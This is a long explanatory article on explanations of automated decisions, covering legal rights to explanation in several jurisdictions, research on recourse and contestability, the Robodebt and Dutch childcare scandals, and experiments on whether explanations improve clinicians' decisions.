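| EU, GDPR | May 2018 | Solely automated, including a score that others draw strongly on | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026, with the doubts described above | Based on the output of an Annex III system, even with a human involved | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
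| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision |
| California, privacy regulations | January 2027 | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The logic, and the outcome for them |
| Australia, Privacy Act | 10 December 2026 | Decisions that a computer program makes or substantially contributes to | The kinds of decisions and data, in a general privacy policy |

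Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now replaced Article 22. The old article banned solely automated decisions, apart from the three exceptions. The new articles generally allow companies to make such decisions if they give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene and contest it. The stricter rules remain only for decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but it does not bind them, so they could accept a less detailed explanation.

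California's rules cover businesses above a certain size and decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. Their test for human involvement is more precise than the EU's. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. When a consumer asks, the business must explain the logic well enough for them to understand how the technology processed their data to produce the result. But the business may leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to a court or regulator, so the consumer cannot easily check whether they are genuine. American credit law has its own rules on refusing credit.

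Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it before it took effect, and passed a new one in 2026. The 2024 law would have required deployers to tell a person the principal reasons for a decision against them, how much the system had contributed and what kinds of data it had used. The person could then have corrected wrong data and appealed. Under the new law, much of what a refused applicant receives will depend on rulemaking.

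Australia requires the least. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make or help to make. A refused applicant could learn from the policy that the lender uses payment records in automated credit decisions. But the new duty does not require the lender to tell her that it had recorded a second missed payment, or that it refused her because of it.

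## Can an explanation help a person overturn a wrong decision?

A loan applicant who accepts that her refusal was correct can look for steps that would get her a better decision later, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she has to show the error and get the lender to reverse its decision. The ability to do this is called contestability. European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but an explanation written for recourse may not help them use it. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that useful advice concerns things a person can change, such as income, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

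### Finding a change the person can make

A search for the nearest successful application may end up telling someone to be younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, avoid this by searching only among actions open to the person. For someone with data x, they look for the action a that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

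A(x) is the set of changes this person could make. Age is not in it, the number of credit cards changes only in whole steps, and people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If the model adds up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does, ordinary optimisation software finds the cheapest action in under a tenth of a second or proves that there isn't one. One of their cost measures is the largest shift in percentile that any input needs:

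cost = max |Q(x + a) − Q(x)|

Q is the share of the population at or below a given value.

The lender's formula was z = −2 + 0.06I − 0.8M, where I is income in thousands of euros and M is the number of missed payments. Approval requires z to be at least 0. Our applicant earns €40,000 and has one missed payment, which she can't undo. If the software tries raises in steps of €1,000, it will find that she needs to earn €47,000. If 40% of people earn €40,000 or less and 52% earn €47,000 or less, the cost of this change is the difference, 0.12. Someone with the same income and three missed payments would need to earn €74,000. If the software considers only raises of up to €20,000, it will report that this person has no recourse under the model.

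Ustun and colleagues used this method to audit credit models. They trained several versions of one model on data from 30,000 credit card customers, with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. Accuracy hardly changed, but the heavier penalties left some people with no recourse and raised the median difficulty of recourse for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39. Some people had no recourse because the model used an input recording whether they had ever defaulted, which nobody can change. Replacing it with an input recording whether they had defaulted recently would solve this. In another test, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median difficulty for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66. A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss both problems.

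### When people follow the advice and still fail

The software can also recommend changes that make no sense. One list for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This would have improved the applicant's result from the model, but paying late doesn't make anyone a safer borrower.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that one action often changes several inputs. Moving to a better-paid job raises a person's income but resets her time with her employer. The first lender in our examples counted years in the job, and its applicant could get the loan by cutting her debts from 45% of her income to 25%. If she gets there partly by changing jobs, her one year of employment becomes zero and her estimated risk of default comes to 21%, which is above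 the 20% limit, so the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, the extra time would have counted in her favour.

The model may also change before she reapplies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers settings where applicants compete for a limited resource. If 50 people raise their scores to exactly last year's cut-off, the cut-off may rise because they compete with each other and with new applicants. The applicant's circumstances may have changed too. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object that existing methods assume nothing else about the person has changed by the second decision. Where possible, they would learn the effects of advice from records of the same people before and after they acted on it.

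Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that screens software engineers and has learned that good ones are often active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company tells rejected applicants to be more active, and some install a tool that posts automatically every day. By the time the company retrains its model, activity no longer indicates skill, so the new model gives it no weight and rejects them again. Advice to get a master's degree is safer because studying can make someone a better engineer.

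König and colleagues simulated this with college admissions. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed its advice. Their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals, but did not fall when the advice was designed to improve their actual grades. The researchers had deliberately made changes that don't improve grades easier to make, so the 80% is not an estimate for real colleges.

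### What makes a decision wrong?

All this advice assumes that the first decision was right. For people who dispute it, Freiesleben and colleagues define errors by the decision maker's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Nobody can observe this in advance. The lender therefore relies on a probability and a threshold, τ, and a decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability for people with the applicant's data:

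approve if P(repays | x) > τ, otherwise refuse

The actual decision can differ from this because the model only estimates the probability and because the data on file may be wrong.

The lender's model gives our applicant a 40% chance of repaying, below the 50% threshold. If that estimate is accurate, 40 of every 100 people like her would repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for those 40. If 60 of the 100 would repay, the refusal is also epistemically wrong, and the lender has departed from its own rule.

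In these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to the rule itself, such as that the threshold is too strict or that a factor is discriminatory. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation, not in court, and a lender should find it hard to reject a complaint that appeals to the lender's own principles.

### Strange explanations of correct decisions

A small example by Freiesleben and colleagues shows that an explanation can clash with common sense even when the decision is correct. Put in terms of loans, each applicant has one score between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. The correct rule therefore approves everyone with a score of 0.5 or higher, but a faulty model approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

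- **Counterfactual:** The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 but would approve one at 0.26. People this similar should get the same answer, so there is an error, but the error is the approval at 0.26.
- **LIME:** For an applicant at 0.60, LIME correctly reports that a higher x lowers the model's estimate. That is backwards, yet the model approves this applicant, as it should.
- **Anchors:** For an applicant at 0.55, the anchor is "approve anyone between 0.25 and 0.75". This conflicts with the sound rule of refusing everyone below 0.5, but approving someone at 0.55 is still right.

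Each explanation reveals a fault in how the model treats data similar to the applicant's, but the decision about the applicant is correct. Most models have faults somewhere, so a lender can admit to one and still defend the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found a clash in real German credit data. A model refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The model, a decision tree that they had allowed to grow without limit, was right for 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. The odd explanation would be a very good reason to examine the model, though it doesn't prove that this person deserved the loan.

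### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models give the same person different answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Four simple rules each misjudge a different group, so all four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people. Everyone's result therefore depends on which rule the organisation happens to choose.

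Marx and colleagues also measured multiplicity in ProPublica's COMPAS data, counting models as rivals if they were at most one percentage point less accurate than the best model. Switching to a single rival could change the predictions for 17% of the defendants. At least one rival made a different prediction for 44% of them.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) suggests calculating a conflict ratio for each individual, which is the share of models that disagree with the majority decision about that person. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 60 refuse our applicant while 40 approve her. Her conflict ratio is 0.4. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

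That is disturbing, but it doesn't prove she should get the loan, since most of the models reject her application. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) claims only that a rival model's approval may give her grounds to question the decision. A high ratio is a good reason for a person to review her file.

The ratio also depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, and a lender could fairly object to that. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built models for Catalonia's prisons from 17,500 releases and found that they disagreed less than the theoretical worst case. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. A lender that copied this policy would approve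 our applicant, but also more people who default.

### Wrong records and missing facts

A refusal based on wrong data is a much simpler case. If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, correcting the record raises our applicant's estimated chance of repaying to 60%, and the lender's own model approves her. To keep refusing her, the lender would have to say that it doesn't trust its model. But if she earned €30,000, the correction would leave her z at −0.2 and she would still be refused.

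She therefore needs to see her file, prove the mistake and find out whether it affected the decision. For the last step, Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people test the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. A typical explanation would not help her find the mistake in the first place. The nearest counterfactual for her was a higher income, which is true but gives her no reason to check her payment record.

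The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that the model never considered. Perhaps she did miss the payment, but she was in hospital that month and paid in full two weeks later. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they would change the decision. The researchers prove that giving an ideal model more information does not increase its mistakes on average. The proof assumes that the model has the extra information for everybody, but in a real appeal people mention facts that help their case, such as a hospital stay, and omit those that hurt it, such as a second loan. The lender's model also has no input for hospital stays, so somebody has to judge how much this one matters.

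### What defenders of explanations can reply

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they ask only for enough to start a review. Explanations do better by that standard. The man who could have had his loan by asking for 38 marks more has a strong claim to a review, even if he can't show that he would have repaid.

Explanations can also show people which entries to check first in a file that may have hundreds. If changing only a person's race would have changed the decision, Huang and Grote think this alone may be enough to contest the decision, whether or not it was the nearest counterfactual. Freiesleben and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis, so their argument doesn't count against explanations in those cases.

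Huang and Grote are pessimistic about explanations that the decision maker chooses. A model might treat white men differently without treating all white people or all men differently, so combinations of inputs have to be checked too, and the number of counterfactuals grows exponentially with the number of suspect inputs. Some errors also take expert knowledge to spot. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. He can use the explanation only if he knows all this. For clerical errors, they think asking people to confirm their records works better than any counterfactual.

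They propose letting people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker and a model card. Our applicant could ask what would have happened without the missed payment, and a case worker might suggest the question. This costs money, and unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data about others. Both papers therefore call for much the same thing in practice, access to the file and to the model, although they start from different standards of proof.

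### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used the income averaging described earlier to claim back welfare payments. The department wrote to people that their reported income didn't match tax records and asked them to confirm or correct it online, but didn't make clear that the system would otherwise use an average. To disprove a debt, people had to find payslips or bank statements, often several years old, although the department had previously collected such evidence from employers itself.

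The averaged income was what Freiesleben and colleagues would call a wrong input, and someone with old payslips could correct it. But the correction fixed only that person's debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people could not cite Carney's.

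Deanna Amato learned of her debt of about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued with Victoria Legal Aid's help, the department obtained her real pay records and recalculated the debt at A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that the original debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

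### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, and according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them why an application had scored highly. Other families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency.

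Many parents received a demand for repayment without learning what they had supposedly done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Parents had to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. If a small part was missing, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

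An explanation of the risk score might have exposed the use of nationality much sooner. It would not have cancelled the debts, because a parent whose paperwork really was incomplete had no error to correct under the rule as the courts then read it. A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament spent years showing that the rule was the problem. The court changed its interpretation, a parliamentary inquiry reported an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

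### Do human reviewers correct the errors?

Laws often rely on a human reviewer to catch wrong automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into three groups, clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. It is hard to believe that so few results deserved a change, though the figure doesn't show how many were wrong.

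People do sometimes reject a system's wrong recommendations. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information about the family.

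Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In one experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this effect among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more careful, or they may already have differed from the other participants.

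None of these studies measured what happens when the person affected appeals with evidence. The reviewer of an appeal has a specific objection to consider, which should make the task easier, but the reviewer may also work for the organisation that made the mistake. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asks for reviewers with the authority to change a decision and for records, made at the time, of what they considered. Herrequest is in an October 2026 comment on Colorado's draft rules, which appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. For our applicant, such a record would show whether anybody checked whose missed payment it was.

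## In medicine, do explanations lead to better decisions?

A doctor who gets advice from a computer can also examine the patient, so she is better placed than most reviewers of automated decisions to notice when the advice is wrong. Developers and regulators hope explanations will help her do so. But two of the best-known faults in medical models were not discovered by reading an explanation of one patient's score.

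### How two faults came to light

One of these is the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that compared several kinds of model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, where 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum like the lender's formula. The asthma pattern turned up in a third model made of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The researchers concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern from the same records.

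They knew how to repair the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

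Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with one curve per input and ten joint tables, on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.857, slightly better than two opaque models at 0.846 and 0.849. Its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the rules from the 1990s had missed the problems with chest pain and heart disease because they happened not to include those conditions. Those readable rules were therefore an incomplete guide to what the network might have learned.

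The other fault was in a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It ranked patients by their predicted healthcare costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients, so a sick Black patient could have the same predicted costs as a healthier white one. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

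An explanation of a single score would probably not have revealed the problem. Suppose the algorithm predicts that two patients will each cost $10,000 next year, mainly because of what they cost last year. The explanation "High spending last year raised this score" is true of both, but a doctor couldn't tell from it that one of them is much sicker and rarely gets to see a specialist. To find the problem, the researchers needed the records of many patients and a measure of health that the algorithm was not designed to predict.

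Researchers have used post-hoc explanations to find some faults in models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes programs meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps and artificially altered images showed that some of them relied on details such as the letter R that marks the patient's right side. But the people who found this were studying the models and could compare many images, while a doctor usually sees one patient's image and has to make a decision.

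### Can clinicians spot a biased model?

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on whether explanations prevent overreliance in diagnosis, with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians received descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked on two cases alone and then on six with a model's predictions. The researchers used a reasonably accurate model for three of those six cases and a deliberately biased one for the other three. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

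Without help from a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, and left out the lungs. This should have made the bias fairly easy to see, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees highlighted collarbones may not realise that the model is estimating the patient's age.

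With the biased model, the groups with and without heatmaps differed by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Plausible values range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have undone part of the damage, perhaps more than half of it, but the experiment provides no good evidence that they did.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations did better in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each of them 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses. One group worked without a language model, and the other three got advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of these forms:

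- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without the model, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list clearly improved accuracy compared with working without the model.

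Part of this gain may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. That is a difference of one case in 20, and the radiologists' average would rise by five points if all of them went from wrong to right on that case. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better advice from that of the reasoning itself. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect when they used only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. But that left few cases, and it removed those where the advice could make the most difference. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

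When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw the list adopted its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. The reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice without making them any better at rejecting wrong advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists would have done better still by accepting all of its advice.

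### Trust without better decisions

Most research on medical explanations tests neither of these things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About 65% of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers considered about 60% of the 51 to be at high risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six deliberately tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes, and two of those found that they did. None measured whether patients got better.

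The more careful studies in the review tend to be less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. When the map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, an accurate model with heatmaps did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency doctors treating real patients. In a trial on breast cancer, more detailed explanations made the 28 clinicians less accurate.

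Ud Din and colleagues also mention an experiment with 92 radiologists that they left out of their main analysis because people rather than software had designed the explanations. Heatmaps, with or without numbers, did not reduce overreliance. The result is still informative because explanations made by hand should be at least as clear as those made by a program.

Explanations matter in treatment as well as diagnosis, though it is often unclear which treatment would have been right. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors set doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no advice. Adding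 a list of the most important inputs made no real difference, with an average shift of 85. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Some said the listed inputs made no physiological sense.

What clinicians say about explanations is weak evidence that explanations improve their decisions. In a survey by Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 39 nurses and doctors reported that explanations increased their trust in a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. They liked feature attributions best, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them. The survey did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with attributions.

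*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make attributions more sensible by having specialists correct them. For example, the software could no longer report that a rise in blood sugar was a reason to give less insulin. Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with a recommended dose and 0.89 when the software also explained its recommendation. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Less experienced clinicians gained the most from the explained advice. When the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense, the benefit shrank or reversed, particularly for these clinicians.

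### Why do the results differ?

The table shows how much accuracy changed when people saw an explanation in addition to a model's answer. It includes two experiments outside medicine, which tested science and engineering students, from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Explanation | Change in percentage points | Statistically clear? |
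|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, accurate model (Jabbour and colleagues) | Heatmap | +1.5 | Not reported |
| Respiratory failure, biased model (Jabbour and colleagues) | Heatmap | +2.3 | No |
| Brain scans (in Ud Din and colleagues) | Saliency map | +0.8 | No |
| Radiology cases (Spitzer and colleagues) | Written reasoning | +7.2 | Yes, but not on matched cases |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Heatmap or written reasoning | −1.0 | No |
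| Verbal logic (Cohen and colleagues) | Written reasoning | +24.0 | Yes |

Some simple arithmetic helps to make sense of these results. Let r be the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of its right answers that people accept, and c the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. Then

people's accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × c

In the verbal logic test, Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the model was right 60% of the time. When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy was 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 48.5%. When they also saw a language model's reasoning, they accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which raised their accuracy to 72.5%. This was higher than the model's own 60%, though people still failed to correct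 more than half of its mistakes.

An explanation that merely persuades people to follow the model makes them more likely to decide correctly when the model is right and less likely to when it is wrong. Suppose the first rate rises from 80% to 90% and the second falls from 40% to 30%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 76% to 84%. With a model that is right only 30% of the time, it falls from 52% to 48%. A hospital that tests explanations only with a good model could therefore conclude that they help, and later find that they worsen decisions about a group of patients for whom the model is often wrong.

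Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found signs of this kind of persuasion in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict from a few facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles improved accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones.

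The results probably differ across these tasks because people can check the explanation in only some of them. In a verbal logic question, the explanation is an argument about a short text, so readers can check it against the text. In a prediction about a student, the facts in the explanation may all be true and the prediction still wrong. With the visual puzzles, people had to translate the explanation into shapes. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the model's answer and 48.8% with the explanation, but only the explanation raised their confidence. Cohen and colleagues consider a mismatch between words and pictures one possible cause, but warn that the two tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations.

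Radiology lies in between. A radiologist can check the statement "there is fluid around the left lung" against the scan, but can't check a coloured patch over the left lung in the same way, because it doesn't specify a finding. The format can also discourage checking. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering a sixth. Ud Din and colleagues report better results for explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. Showing 16 readers similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and showing ten others the evidence for and against a diagnosis improved both their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the model. These studies were small, so they justify larger trials but not changes in practice.

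An explanation can help a doctor without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A language model's written reasons may leave out what determined its answer, but if they point to a real fracture, the doctor can see it and treat it. Faithfulness matters more when an investigator later asks why the model missed a fracture.

### Validation instead of explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), describe how current explanation methods can fail when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. Until better methods exist, they recommend that hospitals focus instead on rigorous validation, both internal (on new patients from the places that supplied the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere). They consider this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations,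 and they warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used. Another critique from the same year, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, argues that explanations produced after a model's decision give doctors only "ersatz understanding" of an opaque model.

The experiments since 2021 mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on heatmaps, but the validation they recommend has limits, as the two cases at the start of this section show. The pneumonia model would have passed internal validation, and probably external validation if the other hospitals also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A trial that let the model decide whom to admit could have exposed the fault, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk. The cost algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs but failed one of how well it identified sick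 people. Validation works only if somebody chooses the right outcome to test, and reading the model or its documentation can help them choose.

Abgrall and colleagues give further arguments for explanation in intensive care. A doctor who has to answer for a decision may not want to base it on advice she cannot understand, and a patient can hardly give informed consent to treatment if nobody can tell him the reason for it. Others argue that patients could even do better with a less accurate model if doctors understand it well enough to use it properly. But Abgrall and colleagues also point out that admitting someone to intensive care often involves intuition that nobody asks the doctor to explain.

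For data in tables, such as the pneumonia records, a hospital may not have to choose between explanation and validation, because doctors can read an interpretable model before the hospital validates it. For scans, there is often no interpretable model of similar quality, so the case for validation is stronger.

### What American regulators require

American law relies on clinicians' ability to review a program's advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026, but it cannot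 remove a condition that Congress wrote into the statute.

The FDA has also issued guidance that calls for developers of AI-based medical software to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had explanations to review, yet most of the harm from the biased model remained. A rule that lets doctors see the basis for a recommendation therefore does not guarantee that they will notice when that basis is flawed.

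The federal office that certifies software for electronic health records took a different approach, closer to a model card. From January 2025, it required developers who supplied predictive tools with certified software to let users see 31 kinds of information about each tool, including its purpose, its training data and how it had performed in external tests. This information doesn't explain a prediction about a particular patient, but it could have helped with the cost algorithm, because a hospital that read "predicted cost" in the description of the output could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing the requirement as part of a broader effort to deregulate.

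In May 2025, a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare began requiring hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost algorithm did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched only for tools that did would have missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

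### When an insurer's software refuses care

Private health insurers in the United States often decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment, and during a long treatment they decide when to stop paying. A patient who is refused coverage is in much the same position as a refused loan applicant, except that her own doctor has usually said she needs the treatment.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over its private Medicare plans for older people. They allege that the company used the program's estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal these refusals, and that more than 90% of the appeals succeed.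 UnitedHealth denies that the program makes decisions about coverage.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the software caused the increase.

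In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law takes precedence over them. He allowed the breach-of-contract claims to continue because the company had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The remaining claims therefore depend on who made the decision, and the families don't have to show that anyone owed them an explanation of how the program reached its estimate.

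Several states have passed laws on the same question:

- **California:** Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software that insurers use in these reviews must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and regulators may inspect it.
- **Texas:** Since September 2025, companies that review treatment for insurers may not use an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse it.
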